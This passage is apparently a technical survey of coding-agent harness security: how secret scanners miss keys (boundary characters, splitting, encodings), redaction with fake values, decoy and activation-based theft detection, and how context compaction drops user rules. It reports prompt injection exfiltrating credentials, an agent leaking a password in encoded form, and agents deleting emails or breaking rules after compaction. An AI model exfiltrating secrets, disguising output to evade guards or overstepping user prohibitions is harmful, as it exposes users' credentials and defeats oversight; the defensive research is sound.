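A scanner can miss a key with a well-known prefix because of the character that follows it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) put generated credentials into different kinds of code and tested three scanners. Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, found an Amazon key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but not in `f(AKIA...)`. The same problem affected six of the nine credential types it could otherwise detect. The rules for those six types accept a key only if certain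 characters follow it, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon. Mishra tried 16 common characters, and Gitleaks rejected 8 of them, including the comma, the closing parenthesis and the ampersand. It can therefore miss a key in the middle of a web address, where the next character is often an ampersand.

A program can also split a value, for instance by printing half a key on each of two lines. Neither half matches a pattern, but the provider receives both and can join them.

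Base64, a standard way to write data as letters and digits, changes every character, so "Summer2024" becomes "U3VtbWVyMjAyNA==". Chen and colleagues found a skill whose developer had stored a secret in this form, which anyone can reverse. Web addresses use percent-encoding, which replaces a dollar sign with %24. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an agent gave away a protected password while explaining this encoding. The benchmark's check detected the plain password in its answer but wouldn't have detected the encoded version alone.

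Mishra did not test encodings and expects another group of failures there. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) tested disguised text and found that its detectors did badly because none of them standardised the text first. Replacing one letter with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet, or inserting an invisible character, can prevent a match. A harness can convert lookalikes, remove invisible characters and decode common formats before scanning.

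This helps most with text from the user's own files, which usually has a standard encoding. An attacker who controls the model's output can choose a less common one. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that a guard on outgoing text missed an encoding it had not been built to handle, whereas a list of permitted destinations doesn't depend on the text.

### Precision and recall on real credentials

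*SecretSifter* (2026) introduces a scanner for web traffic and compares it with others on 198 real credentials from production systems:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 86.8% | about 80% |
| Titus | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| JSluice | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| SecretFinder | 4.3% | 31.8% |

(The 80% is calculated from SecretSifter's precision and its F1 score of 83.2%.) SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms while finding about 63 credentials. A redaction pass with that many false alarms would replace much of the harmless text an agent needs, and its user would probably switch it off.

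The team that built SecretSifter also evaluated it, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the credentials are confidential. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports similar results for SecretSifter on 194 credentials: 86.3% precision and 77.8% recall. Both evaluations report exactly 1,402 false alarms for SecretFinder, so their test sets probably overlap and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Both sets come from web applications, while a coding agent's context contains more commands and error messages.

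Mishra's results show that a scanner's measured recall depends on the test. On 400 generated credentials, recall was 100% for a scanner Mishra wrote, 80% for Gitleaks and 60% for TruffleHog. But each scanner found either all or none of the examples of each credential type, so the test effectively had ten cases rather than 400, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When Mishra built the examples differently, Gitleaks' recall rose to 90%. TruffleHog found Amazon keys only when the matching secret key was nearby. A scanner like this may therefore miss a secret if the harness sends it only one line of a file.

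If a scanner finds each credential 80% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all four credentials in the 40-request session only 41% of the time. Repeating the scan wouldn't help, because fixed rules give the same result on the same text. A missed password would go out in all 37 requests that contain it.

### Three replacements for one line

Once the pass has found a password, it has to put something in its place. Suppose the line is a database address:

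| Replacement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | `postgres://app:Summer2024@db.example.com/orders` |
| Blank label | `postgres://app:REDACTED@db.example.com/orders` |
| Typed placeholder | `postgres://app:__PASSWORD_1__@db.example.com/orders` |
| Fake value | `postgres://app:Kqwbpt7381@db.example.com/orders` |

The blank label reveals the least, but if the context contains several passwords, they all become the same word, and the harness can't tell which one a later command refers to. The model may also treat the password as missing and ask for it or search for it.

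A typed placeholder solves the first problem because each password gets its own number, which the harness can look up in a local table. It also reveals to the provider what kind of secret it replaced. The model may still treat the placeholder as a blank to fill in, and some programs reject it because they require a key of a certain length.

The fake value has the same format as the real one, in this case six letters and four digits. The model can write a normal command with it, and the harness swaps in the real password before running the command. SlotGuard chooses the fake at random from all values with the same format, so the fake reveals only the secret's format. If the harness doesn't make the swap, though, the command will use a wrong password that looks real, which may be hard to diagnose.

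*Prεεmpt* (2025) creates such values by encryption instead. It uses a secret key to turn a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. Anyone with the key can reverse this without a table of replacements, but the key needs protection.

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing values with descriptions, such as "a residential address in a major city". The descriptions preserved some meaning but did not reliably keep identifiers out of the text. This approach would not work for passwords, because a tool needs the actual password to log in.

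### How SlotGuard performed

SlotGuard replaces credentials with fake values, and it replaces private names in file paths, email addresses and server names with placeholders. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes a placeholder for the project folder, then `legal`, then a placeholder ending in `.pdf`, so the model can still tell that the file is a PDF in a legal folder.

SlotGuard also keeps a graph for each session that links a protected value to its other forms, such as a copy inside a longer string or a later mention. It finds these links using keywords and patterns, and isn't designed to recognise paraphrases.

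Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. Some appeared in full, while others were split, embedded in other text, altered or mentioned again in a later turn. The results were:

| Method | Sessions with a leak | Credentials leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Typed placeholders | 100% | 23.5% |
| Fake values without the graph | 100% | 23.5% |
| Full SlotGuard | 0% | 0% |

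The 23.5% comes entirely from split credentials. All 200 in the set leaked under both of the weaker methods, and 200 is 23.5% of 852, so those methods must have caught everything else. The percentage therefore depends on how many split credentials Xia and Park planted, and a real session might contain none. The test does show that the graph can handle the kinds of splitting they planted. Without the graph, fake values leaked as often as placeholders, so the advantage of fake values must be that the agent can work with them better.

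Xia and Park measured this on 200 artificial workflow tasks with four models:

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 31.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| SlotGuard | 93.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 89.5% |

Generic redaction, which replaces paths and secrets with plain labels, left every model with exactly 5 successes in 200. This suggests that the redacted text no longer contained the information the tasks required, so a better model couldn't have helped. SlotGuard didn't lower the success rate of two of the models, but it lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's by about ten points.

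Much of the damage from generic redaction probably comes from hiding file paths, which agents need constantly. In a second test, Xia and Park took 40 file locations from an existing benchmark and made 160 tasks in which the model had to choose the right path. The tasks involved no credentials, but generic redaction still reduced success to 0% for all four models, while SlotGuard achieved 87.5% to 95%. A developer who hides only credentials would probably lose much less than a reader might infer from the 2.5%.

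Credentials matter to some extent. In a 12-task test with a very small model, SlotGuard completed 10 tasks, but only 6 when Xia and Park switched off its fake values. This difference is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the results of the larger test.

The 0% leak rate covers only secrets that Xia and Park planted and labelled. They built the graph to handle embedded, altered and repeated values, then tested it on sessions containing those same kinds of values. They did not test it on real sessions or compare it with the scanners companies use. Nobody in the test tried to work out the hidden values from the remaining text.

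Their attacker was also a curious provider, which runs the model honestly but may keep what it receives. They state that SlotGuard can't stop prompt injection from sending data out. In the 40-request session, SlotGuard could hide the four credentials from the provider if it recognised them, but the instructions on the issue page would still reach the model.

### Putting the real value back

A harness that shows the model fake values and later restores the real ones can leak real credentials to an attacker. Suppose the attacker's instructions cause the model to send every key in its context to an outside address. The context contains only fakes, so the model writes those into a web request. If the harness restores real values in every tool call, it sends the real keys to the attacker, even though neither the model nor the provider ever had them. If it leaves that request unchanged, the attacker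 gets only the useless fakes.

An ordinary request can cause the same mistake. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a project's configuration in a Google Doc and email the link to colleagues. If the context held fake values in place of the real ones, the document would contain only the fakes, unless the harness restored the real values when it called the document tool.

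The harness therefore needs a rule for each secret stating which tools may receive it, in which argument, and for which destination. A credential broker, such as the vault Kenney and colleagues tested, similarly checks the destination.

SlotGuard checks that a placeholder is in the session's table, has the right type and refers to something within the permitted folders. It rejected all 64 invalid placeholders that Xia and Park created, including made-up ones and ones that tried to add shell commands. In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, it failed to contain one, a path to a private login key in the administrator's home folder. It restores a real credential only when a local tool call needs it. Xia and Park don't report testing the most important case here, in which an injection sends a fake credential to an attacker's address.

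The timing of the swap matters too. Ma and colleagues tested BodhiPromptShield, mainly on personal data, and compared restoring values while the agent was planning with waiting until an authorised tool ran. Early restoration left 51.0% of the protected values readable in the text released to the agent, versus 1.6% for late restoration. Waiting reduced the agent's helpfulness by 0.11 points on a three-point scale.

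Like a broker, the harness also has to remove the password from the tool's reply, which it does by putting the same fake back. The substitution can fail if the model changes the fake. For example, some services expect a username and password in Base64. If the model encodes the fake itself, the harness may not recognise the result, and the service will then reject the login.

The table that matches fakes to real values is a new target for intruders. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, an intruder who read half of one session's table recovered half of that session's values. Stealing a session's access key exposed only that session, while stealing the master secret exposed every session. Deleting each table when its session ends limits what an intruder can find.

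### Detecting theft after a secret is in the context

If the pass misses a credential, the provider receives it, but the harness may still stop an attacker from getting it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested three ways to detect such a theft.

They first planted decoy credentials in the context. Moore's team used fake secrets to catch thieves at AI companies, whereas here the harness looks for the decoys in the model's own replies. If the context contains m real credentials and k decoys, and an attacker who can't tell them apart picks one at random, the chance of detection is

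k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With four real credentials, four decoys and a β of 1%, the chance is about 50%. With twelve decoys it is about 74%. An attacker who asks for every key would almost certainly take a decoy too. One who knows which key the agent uses can ask for that one and avoid the decoys, so Chauhan and Revankar keep the real credentials in a separate store and show the model only decoys. SlotGuard's fake values could serve the same purpose, since a fake on its way to an unexpected address is a sign of theft.

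The second method looks inside the model. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Chauhan and Revankar recorded these at the end of the prompt, after the model had read both the credentials and the request. They then measured how far each list was from its normal values on 500 harmless prompts:

D = √( Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + λ) )

Here zᵢ is one of the numbers, μᵢ and σᵢ² are its mean and variance on the harmless prompts, and λ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. A small classifier combines the distances from the last quarter of the model's layers to predict whether the model is about to reveal a credential. It does this before the model writes anything, so encoding the output doesn't hide the theft.

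On Qwen-7B, an open model, the classifier scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for a search for the exact secret in the output. The classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. If those errors were independent, about 45% of harmless 40-request sessions would trigger at least one false alarm. The method also requires the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

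The third method keeps a running total of leakage, in case an attacker extracts a secret one character at a time. After each turn, a trained model scores how closely the reply matches the real secrets compared with 16 alternatives. A single turn can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. Chauhan and Revankar set the limit at 10 bits, so reaching it takes at least three turns, and the method can't catch a secret that leaks in a single turn. The score is an estimate and doesn't guarantee that fewer than 10 bits have leaked.

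Chauhan and Revankar tested the running total on only 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a little information. The running total caught 90% of the attacks, on average at turn 9, while a detector that judged each turn separately caught 12%. The attacks that the running total missed finished before it reached the limit. Chauhan and Revankar report no false blocks, but every conversation contained an attack, so the test gives little evidence of how often the method would block long harmless sessions. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the system keeps it across sessions.

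As tested, none of the three methods covers credentials in tool-call arguments. The attacker in the 40-request session would most likely have the agent send the keys that way, in a web request or a shell command. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend checking the arguments for decoys and accumulated leakage before the harness runs the call.

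## How much accuracy is lost when context is cut?

Redaction changes only a few values in a request, while tiers, eviction and isolation remove much more, some of which the agent may later need. The amount removed is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. In SlotGuard's tests, agents failed nearly all their tasks after generic redaction hid file paths and secrets, while agents in other tests lost half their history and did about as well as before. The loss depends largely on whether the agent can recover the missing text. It can usually reread a file, but compaction often drops instructions that the user typed once, and these may exist nowhere else.

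### Four ways to cut

Suppose the agent in the 40-request session runs a failing test at request 5 and needs the exact error message again at request 30. What it finds depends on how the harness has cut the earlier text:

| Method | What remains at request 30 | How the agent can recover the message |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Nothing from the early requests | Only by chance, since nothing shows that the test ever ran |
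| Masking | The command, with a placeholder for its output | By running the test again |
| Compaction | Whatever the summary kept, perhaps "one test failed" | By running the test again, if the summary mentions it |
| Eviction with a handle | A note of what the harness removed | By one extra call, if the harness kept a copy |

Because the agent may have changed the code since request 5, only a stored copy is sure to contain the original message.

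### Does an agent work better with less to read?

Wen and colleagues argue that a long history dilutes the model's attention. They report that their undefended agent's utility on AgentDojo fell by 57%, from 44.46% on tasks that need up to three tool calls to 19.08% on longer ones. But both figures are shares of all the tasks, not success rates within each group, and they add up to the agent's overall utility of 63.54%. If 60% of the tasks were short, for example, the agent would have completed 74% of the short tasks and 48% of the long ones, a decline of about 36%.

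Long tasks are also harder for reasons unrelated to context length. If an agent gets each call right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete 81% of two-call tasks and 53% of six-call tasks.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks avoids this problem. AgentSys, which keeps raw tool output out of the main context, scored 24.58% on the long tasks and 39.78% on the short ones. It completed about 29% more long tasks than the undefended agent and 11% fewer short ones. We'd expect this if a shorter context helps most when there is a lot to leave out. However, each difference is only about five of the 97 tasks, and isolation alone lowered overall utility in the ablation. The model was also the older GPT-4o-mini, and AgentSys lowered utility on GPT-5.1.

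Mason made a more direct comparison using 18 recorded coding sessions. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the next reply twice, once with the full history and once with old tool outputs replaced by short notes, which shortened the context by 48% on average. Three model judges then compared the replies blind. Of their 54 verdicts, 20 favored the reply from the shorter context, 15 favored the one from the full history, and 19 were ties.

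That difference could easily be chance, especially since three verdicts on one session aren't independent. "No worse" describes the result more accurately than "better". The average also hides two of the 18 sessions in which the model with the shorter context wrote nothing, because the user's message referred to something in an output that had been cut.

### How much history does an agent need?

*ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) tests much smaller histories. It gives the example of an agent that has to settle a dinner bill among roommates. The agent looks up three roommates' contact details at step 8, uses two of the addresses at steps 15 and 16, and needs the third at step 18. A harness that keeps only the newest outputs has dropped the list by then. One that looks for outputs resembling the current step ranks pages about payments above it.

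ContextRender keeps the list because the agent has already used other parts of it. It gives each old tool output the score

U = e^(−0.3a) + (1 − e^(−0.2c)) + s

where a is the output's age in requests, c counts later uses of values from it (with less weight for values that several outputs share), and s measures how closely it resembles the task and the latest messages. An output that is ten requests old gets only 0.05 for its age, but five later uses add 0.63. The harness adds whole outputs, starting with the highest scores and avoiding near-duplicates, until the history budget is full. The rest stay in storage and can return later.

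Kashmira and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web applications, with a history budget of 6,000 tokens. On the 417 harder tasks, the success rates were:

| History sent to the model | GPT-4.1 | Muse Glimmer 30B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.1% | 58.3% | 77.0% |
| Newest tool outputs only | 46.3% | 51.3% | 57.6% |
| A summary | 49.4% | 54.9% | 70.7% |
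| Outputs similar to the latest messages | 48.4% | 52.8% | 67.1% |
| ContextRender | 55.4% | 60.0% | 76.3% |

Truncation that kept only the newest outputs lowered accuracy the most in every column. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the three models, lost more than 19 points, but it lost less than two points on an easier set of 168 tasks.

ContextRender scored higher than the full history with two of the models and about the same with the third. Kashmira and colleagues ran each method once per task, so gaps of a few points may be noise. They varied the token budget only with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On the easier AppWorld tasks, they tried budgets from 3,000 to 24,000 tokens, and success improved little beyond 6,000. In a second benchmark, where the agent looks up answers to eight questions, scores varied by at most three points across budgets from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens.

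The two benchmarks differ in how far back the agent has to look. In recorded AppWorld sessions, 42% of detected reuses came more than ten requests after the original output, compared with 12% for the eight questions. Accordingly, truncation lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 11 points on the easier AppWorld tasks but did not lower it on the questions. A context budget that works for search may therefore be too small for a coding agent that reads a specification early and needs it hours later.

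A score based on reuse could work against a harness meant to limit exposure. If the agent in the 40-request session keeps using one credential from the settings file, the file's score will rise. ContextRender would then tend to keep the whole file in the context, including the three credentials the agent doesn't need.

### Masking and summarising

A summary seems likely to preserve more than a placeholder does, but it doesn't always lead to better work. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. As Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues describe it in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), masking old tool outputs with placeholders solved as many bugs as summarising them and cost less. According to Mason, masking halved the agent's cost. A likely reason masking did as well is that it leaves the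 agent's own messages in place, and these often repeat what mattered in an output. Salle and colleagues point out that the sessions in that test were much shorter than their own and that both methods kept the original task in the context.

Better instructions for the summarising model don't reliably help either. ACON, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, optimises these instructions. Mason reports that it reduced peak token use by 26% to 54%. When Kashmira and colleagues ran ACON on the harder AppWorld tasks, it scored half a point higher than an ordinary summary with GPT-4.1 and with Muse Glimmer, but almost three points lower with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

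Salle and colleagues tested compaction on longer tasks, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the coding agent OpenCode. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild command-line programs and train small language models. The researchers varied the length at which the harness compacted the history, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

The context length at which the harness compacted made no measurable difference for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored about 0.60 on the research papers when the harness compacted at 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 at 160,000. At that lower setting, it averaged 28 compactions per run across all the benchmarks.

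None of the alternatives beat an ordinary summary, and two of them considerably lowered some models' scores. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6's barely changed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarising also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 but didn't hurt the other two models. A method that works with one model may therefore not work with another.

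The researchers also saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. Every detail should have been recoverable, but the scores didn't rise. Either the agents rarely needed the lost details or they didn't look for them.

These scores come from three papers, two programs and a few training tasks, usually with two runs each, and they exclude runs that produced no valid result. The tasks also suit compaction because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its work from disk after every summary.

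### How often does an agent ask for evicted text?

Eviction with a handle costs little if the model rarely asks for the text again. In Mason's tests of Pichay, the rate of these page faults varied enormously:

| Test | Evictions | Evicted files | Page faults | Faults per eviction | Faults per evicted file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 29 recorded sessions | 1,393,000 | Not reported | 354 | 0.0254% | Unknown |
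| Ordinary live session | 15 | 4 | 1 | 6.7% | 25% |
| Live session of 681 turns | 680 | 606 | 659 | 97% | 109% |

There are three reasons to distrust the low fault rate of 0.0254%. The first is that it includes command output and search results, which Mason treats as impossible to reload and therefore unable to cause a fault. Counting only files raises the rate in the ordinary live session from 6.7% to 25%, although that is one fault among four files. Mason doesn't give the number of files for the replay.

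The replay also probably counts the same text many times. It averages 48,000 evictions per session, while Mason's entire collection of 857 sessions contains only about 19,500 file reads and shell commands. This is probably because the harness resends its full history with each request and Pichay removes the same old outputs each time. If so, the number of faults per distinct output would be much higher.

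The most serious problem is that replaying a recorded session can't show how the model would have responded to the eviction. If a file was still in context during the original session, the model had little reason to read it again. The live sessions are better evidence, but there are only two.

In the 681-turn session, the agent worked across several projects and kept needing more files than Pichay left in the context. Operating-system engineers call this thrashing, when a system spends its time reloading things it has just removed. At one point, Pichay repeatedly evicted three small files that the agent kept reading back in. During planning, the agent cycled through the same seven files. The session ended when it reached the provider's rate limit, with plenty of room left in the context window.

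Pichay reduced the context in that session from 5,038 kilobytes to 339 at best, but the larger figure includes copies that the agent had reread because of earlier evictions, so removing those copies accounts for part of the apparent saving. Thrashing also undoes the security benefit of eviction, since a settings file that is reread after every eviction is in the context almost as often as one that is never evicted.

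### When a summary drops a rule

An agent can finish its task and still do something the user prohibited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything.

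The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterward in 30 of them. The summary included the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of the final message, so they may involve only about 20 different summaries.

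*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same effect in seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked it to break the rule. With the full history, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time. Models that had never received the rule took the prohibited action 47% of the time, so compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

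Chen also tried putting the same rules in different parts of the context, with three of the models:

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The system message was unaffected because the harness doesn't compact it. The effect of compaction also depended on the rule. Violations of the ban on outside email rose by 62 points, but violations of a rule against reading a private login key rose by only 10, probably because models are already reluctant to read one. Compaction is therefore most likely to cause harm where a company's rule differs from what a model would do by default.

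Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A harness that uses a cheap model for summaries may lose rules that its main model would have kept.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so these rates are higher than they would be in a harness that allowed longer ones. Summaries limited to 300 words kept 88% of the rules, compared with 23% for those limited to 15 words. But the longer summaries that coding agents write also lose rules. The program-rebuilding tasks that Salle and colleagues used came with three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, although the harness included an instruction to keep the user's constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex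 dropped all three in 80% of its summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three, and lost an average of about one rule for every two summaries.

The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so losing these rules doesn't explain it. An agent that is already cheating may have no reason to repeat the rules in its summary.

Real users' instructions did better overall. In 44 coding sessions with Claude Code, the next summary kept 81% of 269 instructions. It lost 6% of those describing what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can often work out what to build from its files, but a request to leave a folder alone usually leaves no trace in them.

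### Copying rules word for word

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session. Each new summary is based on the last one. If an instruction had an independent 81% chance of surviving each compaction, only 35% of instructions would survive five. Some kinds of instruction probably survive repeatedly while others vanish at once, but losses would still accumulate. In Chen's test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

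To keep rules from being lost or altered during compaction, a harness can store each one outside the history and copy it word for word into the context after every compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, so the rules didn't make them refuse ordinary work. Asking for a better summary doesn't solve the problem, because the summarising model still selects and rephrases the instructions.

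Wang and colleagues have a model collect the user's constraints in a list, which the harness appends to each summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints in their three main tests. The ordinary compactors they tested, most of them based on small open models, kept 17% on average. Those tests placed invented constraints in long conversations about other things, so they may be harder than summarising a real session.

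Restoring a lost rule can leave other errors in the summary. When Wang and colleagues repeated "don't act until I tell you to" right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one of the original sessions, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. A harness should therefore copy the user's request as well as the rules.

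A system that pins text also has to choose what to copy by its source. If it pinned anything that sounded like a rule, it would also preserve an attacker's instructions from a web page. Agents can still break a rule pinned from the right source. When a later message impersonated the operator and withdrew the rule, agents broke it 17% of the time, or 10% when the pinned text warned that nothing in the conversation could override it. If the user typed a password into an instruction, an exact copy will put the password back into the context after every compaction.

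### The case for keeping everything

The 2026 results give little support to the idea that a shorter context makes an agent more accurate, at least for the strongest models tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on the harder AppWorld tasks with its full history, and even ContextRender only came close. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from earlier compaction. These results partly support the reasonable objection that modern models handle long contexts well, so cutting context adds a risk for little gain.

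The same results show that those models often lose little accuracy when the harness chooses well what to keep and the agent can recover the rest. This does not hold when an answer depends on nearly all the text. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which a GPT-5 agent that relied on compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark, where a few documents contain the answer, and 0.1 on one that requires comparing almost every line of the input. No rule for choosing which old outputs to keep would help much with the second kind of task.

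The cost of changing earlier text is harder to avoid, because less of the request then comes from the provider's cache. When Mason replaced 12 turns of conversation with one sentence, the cached share fell from 100% to 25% for one turn. Kashmira and colleagues report that ContextRender costs 10% to 32% less than sending the full history, but they assume the same cached share for both. ContextRender chooses its outputs again before every request, so its real share is probably lower. At their prices of $2 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, input costs an average of $0.65 per million tokens if 90% are cached and $1.25 if half are. If the full history had the 90% share and ContextRender the 50% share, ContextRender would have to send about half as many tokens to break even on input.

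A single small edit can be an even worse bargain. Suppose a harness removes 10 kilobytes of text, about 2,400 tokens, near the start of a context, and the provider has to process the following 100,000 tokens again. At the same prices, the edit costs an extra 15 cents and saves about a tenth of a cent on each later request, so a 40-request session would end well before the roughly 125 requests needed to recover the cost. Mason recommends batching such edits, which spreads the cost but leaves unwanted text in the context until the next batch. If that text is a password or an attacker's instructions, removing it immediately may be worth the 15 cents.
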